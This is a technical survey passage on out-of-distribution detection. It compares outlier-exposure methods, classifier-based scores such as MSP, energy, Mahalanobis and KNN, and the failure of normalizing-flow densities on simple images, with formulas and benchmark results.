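Researchers have proposed several ways to make a supervised detector depend less on its particular outliers. One is to modify the outliers during training so that they cover more ground. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from an upper limit on what a mismatch can cost. Let $R_{\text{I}}$ be the classification loss on ID data and $R_{\text{A}}$ the loss on auxiliary outliers, with weight $\alpha$. Let $R_D$ be the same total with the outliers met in use in place of the auxiliary ones. Under certain assumptions, the trained model $\hat{w}$ satisfies, with high probability,

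$$R_D(\hat{w}) \le \min_w\big[R_{\text{I}}(w)+\alpha R_{\text{A}}(w)\big]+\alpha L\,W(D_{\text{O}},D_{\text{A}})+\text{sampling error}.$$

Here $W(D_{\text{O}},D_{\text{A}})$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real and the auxiliary outliers, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. $L$ is the fastest rate at which the outlier loss can change with distance.

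In the one-dimensional example, the loss on an outlier is $\log(1+e^{8-4x})$, which changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. The outliers at $-4$ are 8 units from the training outliers, so their loss can be at most 32 higher, and the actual increase is about 24. Outliers at $x=12$ are also 8 units away, but the detector rejects them more firmly than any it was trained on, so the distance gives only an upper limit on the extra loss.

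DAL, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains on the worst outliers within a distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary ones. For each auxiliary outlier, the algorithm searches for a small change to its features that makes the network most wrongly confident, taking ten steps uphill on the loss with a penalty for moving far. The network then trains on the changed features. In the guarantee, the mismatch term shrinks from $W$ to $\max(W-\rho,0)$, so a mismatch no larger than $\rho$ adds nothing. However, a larger $\rho$ makes the training task harder and raises the first term.

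In the example, the radius must be at least 8 to cover outliers at $-4$. But the ID data are only 4 units from the training outliers, so with a radius of 8 the detector would train on "outliers" that are indistinguishable from ID data. DAL can extend the region that the auxiliary outliers cover, but it cannot reach the far side of the ID data without also covering the ID data. It still assumes that future outliers will lie near the auxiliary ones, within a distance that someone has to choose.

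Within those limits, DAL works well. Wang and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers and tested on five other datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the average FPR95 fell from 43.1% with ordinary outlier exposure to 29.7% with DAL. With CIFAR-10, it fell from 4.7% to 2.7%. The gains on CIFAR-100 were uneven: FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers, but only from 54.3% to 49.4% on photographs of places. In the harder test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it fell from 29.4% to 25.5%. They tuned the settings on held-out ID data and auxiliary outliers, without using the test outliers. Still, a very broad web collection is a favourable starting point, and these tests covered only new classes, not fog or night.

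DivOE takes a similar approach but changes the pixels instead of the features. In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) leave part of each batch of outliers unchanged and shift the pixels of the rest, in several small steps, in the direction that most increases the outlier loss. This creates new outliers closer to the current boundary between ID and OOD. They report that DivOE had a lower average FPR95 on both CIFAR sets than the methods they compared it with. They also report that it had an advantage over methods that only select among the given outliers when the supply of outliers shrank. Ordinary outlier exposure, they found, did best with the most diverse of five groups of outliers.

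DivOE depends on the given outliers being a useful starting point. In the one-dimensional example, its shifts would move outliers from 4 towards 2 and tighten the boundary on that side. This helps with outliers that resemble the ID data more than the training outliers did, but a small shift cannot move an outlier from 4 to $-4$.

### Making outliers from ID features

Virtual outlier synthesis, or VOS (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), trains a detector without collected outliers. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each ID class, draws artificial features from the regions where these distributions have low density, and trains the network to separate them from real ID features. In the one-dimensional example, it would draw outliers from both tails and learn to reject $-4$ as well as 4, which would make its score close to a density score.

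VOS assumes instead that future outliers will fall in low-density regions of the feature space the network learned to tell the ID classes apart. If the network maps a pallet to the same features as a patch of road, no sampling in that space can help detect the pallet.

VOS did poorly in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Its average FPR95 was 33.6% on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, while an ordinary classifier with an energy score, trained without any outliers, had 33.2% and 69.8%. Wang and colleagues developed a competing method, but they ran all methods on the same type of network and used the recommended settings for each. If these results are typical, synthetic outliers add little for small images, and the large gains in the comparison come from real outliers.

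### Collecting outliers in use

A deployed camera records the outliers that matter, mixed with ordinary frames and without labels. WOODS, from *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022), learns from such a mixture. If a fraction $\pi$ of the frames are outliers, the mixture has the density $p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\pi)p_{\text{in}}+\pi p_{\text{out}}$. An ideal detector that separates clean ID data from the mixture ranks images by

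$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{mix}}}=\frac{1}{(1-\pi)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}},$$

which rises and falls with $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$. With unlimited data, nobody would have to pick out the outliers by hand, because the mixture yields the same ranking as a pure sample of them. In practice, WOODS minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts, subject to limits on false alarms and on classification errors.

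Foggy frames are also part of the mixture, and because they are rare in the clean data, this objective pushes the detector to reject them. SCONE, from *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023), is designed to keep accepting and correctly classifying such frames while rejecting new objects. It requires the detector to accept clean ID images by a margin, so that images with only a changed appearance are more likely to be accepted too. This relies on changed conditions shifting the network's scores less than new objects do, which would not hold in thick enough fog.

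WOODS and SCONE both assume that future outliers will resemble those already recorded. In their main experiments, the outliers in the unlabelled mixture and those in the test come from the same datasets. In that setting, WOODS detected outliers better than outlier exposure did with the same mixture, and SCONE kept accuracy on corrupted images higher than WOODS did. These results are good evidence of how the methods would perform on a camera that records the same kinds of debris month after month. They provide little evidence of whether the methods would detect a pallet when no pallet had been recorded before.

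### Few outliers or none

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that can train without outliers and also use however many are available. The experiments cover text and sound, not images. A language model turns each piece of a sentence into a feature vector, and an earlier detector averaged these vectors before measuring their distance from the training data. Averaging can hide differences, since the pairs $(1,1),(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1),(1,-1)$ both average to zero. AP-OOD instead learns a set of directions, gives more weight to the vectors that point along each direction, and sums the squared deviations from the training data to get a distance $d^2$. If outliers are available, training decreases $d^2$ for ID inputs and increases it for outliers.

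Squared distance reduces the problem with one-sided training outliers. In the one-dimensional example, a detector using squared distance that learned to reject 4 would also reject $-4$. The two-dimensional problem remains, because training with outliers favours directions that separate those particular outliers from the ID data. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of outliers determines the shape of the boundary, and that this shape may not suit outliers met later.

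For a model that summarises BBC news, AP-OOD without training outliers had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, against 27.8% for the best earlier method. With 10,000 outliers from general web text, it fell to 0.1%. For an English-to-French translation model, the outliers came from another web collection, and the effect varied widely with the text:

| Test outliers | FPR95 without training outliers | FPR95 with 100,000 training outliers |
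|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Law | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Medical | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Average of eight sets | 75.3% | 49.4% |

Training with outliers helped a great deal on average but hurt results on legal and medical text, so a hospital using the translator would have done better without them. Even the version trained without outliers relied partly on them, because Hofmann and colleagues used held-out auxiliary outliers to choose its settings.

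In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) deliberately trained and tested their detector with different kinds of outliers. Their data are sensor recordings of signals such as heartbeats, movements and sounds. When the test outliers came from the same kind of sensor as the ID data, the training outliers came from other kinds, and vice versa. The detector scores inputs by their distance from the ID features and uses outliers only to shape those features, so it depends on them less than a classifier trained to accept or reject inputs directly.

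In three of the four comparisons, the mismatched outliers helped slightly. On multivariate recordings from the same kind of sensor, for example, FPR95 fell from 6.1% to 4.9%. In the fourth, on multivariate recordings from other kinds of sensor, it rose from 3.3% to 4.2%. The rise came entirely from a mixed group of less common sensor types, where FPR95 went from 1.3% to 5.6%. All five larger groups improved a little. Blending examples to make the outliers more varied brought the average down to 3.0%. A plain classifier trained to separate ID data from the same outliers had an FPR95 of 7.4%, more than twice that of the distance-based detector trained without outliers.

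## Can a classifier trained without outliers detect either kind of shift?

A classifier learns from labelled ID images alone, and several of the numbers it computes to predict a label can serve as an ID score. This avoids the risk of choosing the wrong auxiliary outliers. But the classifier is trained only to tell the known classes apart, so its training controls only indirectly how those numbers change when a pallet or fog appears.

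### Four common scores

The classifier's final layer turns the features $f(x)$ of an image $x$ into one raw output for each class, the logit $z_k(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Two popular scores use these outputs, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the most probable class, and the energy score:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},\qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}.$$

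Taking the logarithm of the MSP shows how the two are related:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k z_k(x)-S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

The MSP depends only on the gaps between the highest logit and the others, while the energy score depends mostly on the highest logit's value. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), an ID image and a photograph of a house number have nearly equal MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

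However, adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes neither the probabilities nor the classification loss. Training therefore doesn't directly control the overall logit level that the energy score measures, and ID images need not have a higher level than outliers. This may partly explain why the energy score works so unevenly. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on several classifiers for ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class ImageNet collection. The average AUROC was 0.84 for a ResNet-50, 0.72 for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and 0.59 for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network.

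Other scores use the features. One is the Mahalanobis score $M(x)$ of Lee and colleagues, the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the features. With a single layer there are no weights to tune, so it needs only ID data. The nearest-neighbour (KNN) score doesn't assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x)=-\lVert \hat f(x)-\hat f_{(k)}\rVert.$$

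It scales every feature vector to length 1, written $\hat f$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image.

### Generalized ODIN

Yen-Chang Hsu and colleagues developed *Generalized ODIN* to remove ODIN's need for tuning on outliers. They begin with the fact that a classifier's probabilities take for granted that the image is ID. If $d_{\text{in}}$ stands for "the image is ID", then

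$$p(y\,|\,d_{\text{in}},x)=\frac{p(y,d_{\text{in}}\,|\,x)}{p(d_{\text{in}}\,|\,x)}.$$

Suppose a picture of a pallet has a 0.1 probability of being ID and a 0.09 probability of being both ID and a car. The classifier's output for "car" is then 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. Both probabilities are low, as they should be for an outlier, but the classifier outputs only their ratio.

Hsu and colleagues therefore build the ratio into the network by computing each logit as

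$$z_k(x)=\frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $h_k(x)$ measures how well the features match class $k$, for example by their cosine similarity to a learned direction. The network trains on ID labels with the ordinary classification loss, and the detector uses the largest $h_k$, or in some versions $g$, as its score. Suppose there are two classes, an image has cosine similarities of 0.3 and 0 with them, and $g$ is 0.05. Dividing by $g$ gives logits of 6 and 0, so the classifier assigns the first class a probability above 0.99. The detector's score is 0.3, far below the maximum of 1.

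Hsu and colleagues hope that $h_k$ and $g$ will behave like the numerator and the denominator. The network can lower its loss on a training image by raising $h_k$ for the correct class or by lowering $g$. For a typical image it can easily reach a high $h_k$, so it has less need to lower $g$. For an unusual image $h_k$ stays low, so the network lowers $g$ instead. They call this a tendency rather than a guarantee, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to learn the two probabilities without outliers.

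The method keeps ODIN's pixel shift but doesn't use outliers to choose its size $\varepsilon$. Hsu and colleagues try six values and keep the one that gives held-out ID images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{in}}^{\text{val}}}S(\hat x_\varepsilon),$$

where $\hat x_\varepsilon$ is the shifted image. This assumes that a shift that greatly raises ID scores will raise outlier scores less.

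The method did well on small images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on house numbers, the cosine version of Generalized ODIN had an FPR95 of 23.0%, compared with 81.1% for the MSP. The Mahalanobis detector reached 17.5% when tuned on house numbers, but 56.7% when it weighted all layers equally and used no outliers. The new network design lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.9%.

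Hsu and colleagues then separated semantic shift from covariate shift, which they call non-semantic shift. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 of the 345 classes in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The table gives the AUROC for each detector, all tuned without outliers.

| Test images | Shift | MSP | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | Semantic | 0.751 | 0.536 | 0.698 |
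| Sketches of known classes | Covariate | 0.755 | 0.595 | 0.845 |
| Sketches of new classes | Both | 0.818 | 0.604 | 0.891 |
| Quick drawings of known classes | Covariate | 0.788 | 0.674 | 0.969 |

New classes in the familiar style were the hardest to detect, and plain MSP detected them better than the more elaborate methods did. This casts doubt on the results for small images, where the outliers usually differ from the ID data in both content and style. House numbers, for example, don't look much like CIFAR photographs, so some of the improvement in detecting them may come from sensitivity to style. The finding doesn't establish that semantic shift is harder to detect in general, because replacing photographs with line drawings changes their appearance far more than light fog does.

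### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is using a classifier at all. Scores based on its outputs measure whether the label is uncertain, and those based on its features measure whether the features are unusual. An outlier can have a confident label and ordinary features, and an in-distribution image can have an uncertain label or unusual features.

In their clearest example, they trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they used CIFAR-10's dogs as outliers, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur or a face is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

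Output-based scores can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so no threshold on the MSP could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

These examples are extreme, because a classifier with two or three classes doesn't need to learn fine distinctions. But output-based scores also did poorly with 14 ImageNet-1K classifiers. As outliers, Li and colleagues used textures, the wildlife collection iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes chosen to look like ImageNet photographs. The average FPR95 of the MSP was 66.5%, and those of the energy score, the highest logit and the entropy (the spread of the class probabilities) were also above 60%. Guessing would give 95%, so the scores are better than chance, but they still accept most outliers.

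The opposite error occurs when an ID image has several reasonable labels. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one of the known objects but are labelled with only one. Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same problem would arise if the driving camera's classifier had to label a person pushing a bicycle as either "pedestrian" or "cyclist". A detector using the MSP may flag the frame even if the training set contains hundreds like it.

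Some researchers try to separate this kind of ambiguity from the model's own lack of knowledge, for example by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects how little ID data the networks had. With unlimited ID data, a Bayesian model would become certain of its parameters, and the disagreement would vanish even on outliers. When they tested this with a Bayesian final layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training data grew.

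Detecting covariate shift also conflicts with how developers design and train classifiers, because they want changes in appearance to affect the predictions as little as possible. The better the camera's classifier copes with fog, the less its outputs change when fog appears. The MSP can therefore detect fog only to the extent that fog makes the label uncertain, which may be what a driver needs but isn't the same as detecting a changed distribution.

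Li and colleagues report a similar result for text. They took a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs from image captions, which have the same three labels. FPR95 was between 95% and 96% for all four output-based scores, no better than guessing.

### An oracle that knows the outliers

The Mahalanobis score can have a low AUROC because the features don't distinguish outliers from ID images, or because they do but the score doesn't use the difference. Li and colleagues separated these causes by building detectors with access to the test outliers. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, with the same three sets of outliers as above.

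One of these detectors, the oracle, is a linear classifier trained to separate ID features from outlier features and tested on held-out examples. Another uses the Mahalanobis score on a reduced set of features. To build it, Li and colleagues found the main directions in which the ID and outlier features vary, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the shortfall of the ordinary Mahalanobis score splits into three parts:

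$$1-A_{\text{Maha}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{reduced}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{reduced}})}_{\text{other error}}.$$

On the harder sets, even the oracle confused some outliers with ID images. Removing the irrelevant features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. This removal closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the vision transformers.

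A simple calculation shows how irrelevant features can lower AUROC so much. Suppose that ID images have 512 independent features, the number in a ResNet-18, each with a standard normal distribution, and that outliers differ in only one feature, whose mean is 4 instead of 0. A detector that uses this feature alone has an AUROC of 0.995. The Mahalanobis score sums the squares of all 512 features. For ID images, this sum has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. The outliers' mean is only 16 higher, so the AUROC falls to about 0.64.

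Someone who knew the outliers could keep only the feature that distinguishes them, but that feature wouldn't help detect outliers that differ in another. Li and colleagues found the same with real features. For one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on textures and iNaturalist. Someone building a detector from ID data alone can't tell which directions will matter.

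Li and colleagues go too far, however, in calling the oracle's error irreducible for any feature-based method. Their oracle is linear, so it can only separate groups that lie on different sides of a flat boundary. If the ID features formed a ball and the outliers a shell around it, a linear classifier would do no better than guessing, but distance from the center would separate them perfectly. The error they attribute to indistinguishable features is therefore an estimate, and a more flexible detector could have a lower error.

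### New classes without a new style

Many test sets for semantic shift come from different sources than the training data, so a detector can do well on them by reacting to differences in style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built a test set to avoid this. They started from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn, so that both sets of images were collected in the same way. They removed the 1,000 known classes and any broader or narrower classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed all living things because the biological categories overlap too much. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six more removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

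They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, an earlier dataset of new classes from another source, the best score beat the MSP by 5.5 percentage points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, none beat it by as much as one point. Most of the apparent progress on new classes disappeared when the difference in style was removed.

Even the small remaining gains were not always real improvements. The highest logit beat the MSP by 0.7 points, mostly because it gave higher scores to ordinary ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled wrongly. It did not rank the new classes any lower than the MSP did. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky changed the task to catching every wrong prediction, the MSP led by 2.8 points.

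They also compared the two kinds of shift directly, using ImageNet-OOD for new classes and ImageNet-R for artworks and other renditions of known classes. They grouped the images from both datasets by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, as measured by a separate network. At equal distances, the energy score and two newer methods detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. In another test, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. The energy score ranked the original photograph above more than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version above only 84%.

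Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on anything the classifier has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied seven scores to ResNet-50 networks with random, untrained weights. Blurred images still scored as OOD, while noisy images tended to score as more ID than ordinary photographs. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images was near chance. They argue that an untrained network hasn't learned what is ID, so a sound detector should do no better than chance on any of these sets. This argument is weaker for scores such as Mahalanobis and KNN, which compare an image with stored ID features even when the network is random. Either way, a good result on blur is poor evidence that a classifier has learned what its classes look like.

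### Results on changed conditions

If the scores react so strongly to style, they might detect covariate shift well. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods, including their own, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows their AUROCs for three covariate-shifted datasets beside Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's results for new classes, which are averages over 13 networks. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other damage.

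| Score | New classes, other source (OpenImage-O) | New classes, same source (ImageNet-OOD) | Damaged images (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| KNN | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Of the four scores, KNN was the best at detecting damaged images and renditions and the worst at detecting new classes from the same source. A camera that used it might detect fog fairly well and still accept many frames with pallets. The problem is worse when both kinds of shift are present. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that KNN ranked a sketch of a known class above a photograph of a new class 26% of the time, and that the MSP did so 46% of the time. A threshold strict enough to reject the new objects would therefore also reject most of the sketches.

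The scores did much worse on other changes. The MSP, energy and KNN scores had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected to match the original ImageNet. This is hardly a failure, since the images were meant to be similar. More surprisingly, all four scores had AUROCs below 0.5 on pictures from BigGAN, a network that generates images of the known classes. The generated pictures scored as more ID than real photographs, perhaps because BigGAN tends to produce typical examples of a class.

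Averaged over all eight sets used by Mondal and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.68 for the MSP, 0.69 for energy, 0.68 for KNN and 0.59 for Mahalanobis. The best method, which adjusts the temperature of the softmax before taking the highest probability, reached 0.72, and the method Mondal and colleagues proposed came second with 0.71. These averages are a poor guide to detecting changes in weather or lighting because the eight sets also include adversarial images, generated images and photographs with several labels.

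### Where the simple scores work

Li and colleagues show that classifier-based scores come with no guarantee, but a score can still be useful if it usually falls when an outlier appears. An ordinary classifier is already a decent detector of images very different from its training data. In Mondal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, KNN had the highest average AUROC, 0.92, and the MSP had 0.90. On ImageNet-1K, the energy score averaged 0.89 on far-OOD sets and 0.76 on near-OOD sets.

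Two methods that edit the features before computing a score did somewhat better on ImageNet-1K, averaging 0.89 across the near and far sets, compared with 0.84 for energy. But Mondal and colleagues tuned their own method's settings on outliers from OpenImage-O, which was also the source of one of the test sets. Their method is therefore a supervised detector, and its lead is weaker evidence of what ID data alone can achieve.

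Guglielmo and Masana improve the energy score without using outliers. Their method replaces the largest feature value of a new image with the average largest value across the training images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. This keeps the order of the features but discards their original sizes. The network then computes its logits and the energy score from the new values. The average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.85 for ConvNeXt-B and from 0.84 to 0.87 for the ResNet-50. Some of the failures of output-based scores are therefore specific to particular networks and can be fixed with ID data.

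Pretraining on more images also helps. A network trained on varied images before learning the ID classes may already have features that distinguish cats from dogs, even if its final task doesn't require them. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally also detected outliers better with the MSP. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did especially well on ImageNet-OOD, but ImageNet-21K contains the classes that were supposed to be new.

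The largest of the 14 networks they compared, a vision transformer called DINOv2 ViT-G/14, was pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. On ImageNet-OOD, its FPR95 was 56% with the MSP and 45% with the highest logit, compared with 77% and 80% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Pretraining thus made a large difference, but even with the highest logit the detector accepted almost half of the new objects, and there was still some error in the oracle test with this network's features.

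## Why do densities fitted to pixels rate some outliers as more likely than the training data?

A density model fitted to pixels has to account for the whole image, including details that a classifier can ignore because they don't help it tell the known classes apart. The detector uses the model's density $p_\theta(x)$ as the ID score. In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested rejecting low-density inputs, arguing that a neural network was trained on too few examples like them to be reliable.

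Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise the average log-density of the training images. If $p$ is the true ID distribution, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(p\,\|\,p_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta(x)] - H(p),$$

which is zero only when the model is perfect. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the ID data are, and training can't change it. Papers on this subject usually call $p_\theta(x)$ the "likelihood" of the image.

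### How a normalizing flow computes a density

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z=f(x)$ of the same length. Training makes the vectors of ID images resemble samples from a standard Gaussian distribution. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density of the image:

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log \mathcal{N}(f(x);0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

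The second term, the Jacobian term, corrects for stretching. If $f$ doubles all lengths along one dimension, the same probability covers twice as much space around $z$ as around $x$, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $z$. Without this term, the network could give every image a high score by mapping them all close to the origin.

For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, the Jacobian is a matrix with over nine million entries, and its determinant is expensive to compute in general. Coupling layers make it cheap. Each layer copies one part of the image, $x_a$, and uses it to transform the rest, $x_b$:

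$$y_a=x_a,\qquad y_b=(x_b+t(x_a))\odot e^{s(x_a)}.$$

The shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ come from an ordinary neural network, which doesn't have to be invertible. Because $x_a$ is still available after the layer, we can recover $x_b$ as $y_b\odot e^{-s(x_a)}-t(x_a)$. The Jacobian is triangular, so the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the entries of $s$. Later layers transform the parts that earlier layers copied.

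In a simple example, the image has two pixels and the model has one layer. The first pixel has a brightness of 0.60, for which the network outputs $t=-0.60$ and $s=\log 20\approx 3$. If the second pixel is 0.62, the layer turns it into $0.02\times 20=0.4$, which contributes about 2.0 to the log-density. If the second pixel is 0.90, the layer turns it into 6, which contributes about $-15.9$. The density is therefore high when the network can predict one part of the image accurately from the other.

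### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and compared the densities of CIFAR-10 test images with those of SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They repeated this with Fashion-MNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing) in place of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) in place of SVHN. The table gives the average of $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, in bits per dimension. A lower number means a higher density.

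| Training data | New images from the same set | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The difference of 1.075 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions. On average, the model gave a house number a density around $2^{3300}$ times that of a CIFAR-10 image. Nearly the whole distribution of scores was shifted, so the difference was not caused by a few odd images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of about 0.06 for this pair of datasets with two kinds of flow.

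The failure occurs in only one direction, as flows trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.98 or more. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure outside flows, with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it, and with a variational autoencoder, which models images through a compressed code. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and house numbers had the higher density throughout training. A plain gray image had an even higher density than the house numbers, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

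### Outliers near the mean

One early explanation was the Jacobian term. When Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-density into its two parts, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for the training images, as it should be, but the Jacobian term was so much higher that it outweighed the difference. They then trained a version of Glow whose Jacobian term is the same for every image. House numbers still had the higher density, so the Jacobian term can't be the whole explanation.

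Their own explanation concerns variance. If outliers from a distribution $q$ have the same mean $x_0$ as the ID data, a second-order expansion around that mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\big\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariance matrices. Near a peak, the log-density curves downward, so outliers that vary less than the ID data have a higher average. House numbers have about the same mean brightness as CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance in all three colour channels. For the simplified Glow, the formula then predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever values training gives the parameters, which fits the failure of averaging. It also correctly predicted that shifting images towards gray would raise their density.

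When there are many dimensions, slightly lower variance is enough to make outliers score as more likely than the training data. Suppose the ID data follow a standard Gaussian, the model fits them perfectly, and the outliers have 10% less variance in every dimension. The density score then has an AUROC of 0.41 with 20 dimensions and 0.002 with 3,072.

This explanation is incomplete for real images. Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion a crude approximation because it is accurate only near $x_0$, the average image, and most images are far from it. The final step of their calculation also ignores correlations between pixels, which matter a great deal.

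### Predictable pixels and simple images

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the flow's coupling layers. In a common design, each layer copies half the pixels and transforms the other half in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict most transformed pixels from their immediate neighbours. This works on almost any photograph. A flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the transformed pixels of handwritten digits well, especially in the black background, and so gave the digits a high density.

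They then had each layer predict one half of the image from the other half, which should be much harder. The first layer predicted poorly, but the second and third reproduced the missing halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The network was trained on clothing, so it could not have inferred the top of a digit from the bottom alone. The first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to predict the top.

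Narrowing the network that computes $s$ and $t$ made both tricks harder. With this change, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower density than clothing, but a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than portraits. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because changing the mechanism changed the result, but they don't show that local prediction is the only cause.

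Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found a similar pattern without examining the model's internals. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest density to images of a single colour, followed by three sets of grayscale pictures with large black backgrounds, and the lowest to random noise. When they averaged the noise images over larger and larger blocks of pixels, until only one colour was left, the density rose at every step.

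They measured complexity by the size of the image after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-density was stronger than $-0.9$ across all the datasets. Compressed size therefore ranked the images almost as the trained models did, even though PNG compression uses no information about animals or vehicles. This fits the explanation based on coupling layers, because images with predictable pixels are also easy to compress.

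### The typical set

In high dimensions, even a perfect model can assign a high density to an image that isn't normal, because density is probability per unit of volume. The explanations above all assume that a high density should mean an image is normal.

Consider a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{3072}{2}\log(2\pi)-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

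The squared distance from the origin, $\lVert x\rVert^2$, has a mean of 3,072, so samples typically lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ away, and more than 99.9% lie between 53 and 58. But the log-density is $3072/2=1536$ nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher at the origin than at that typical distance.

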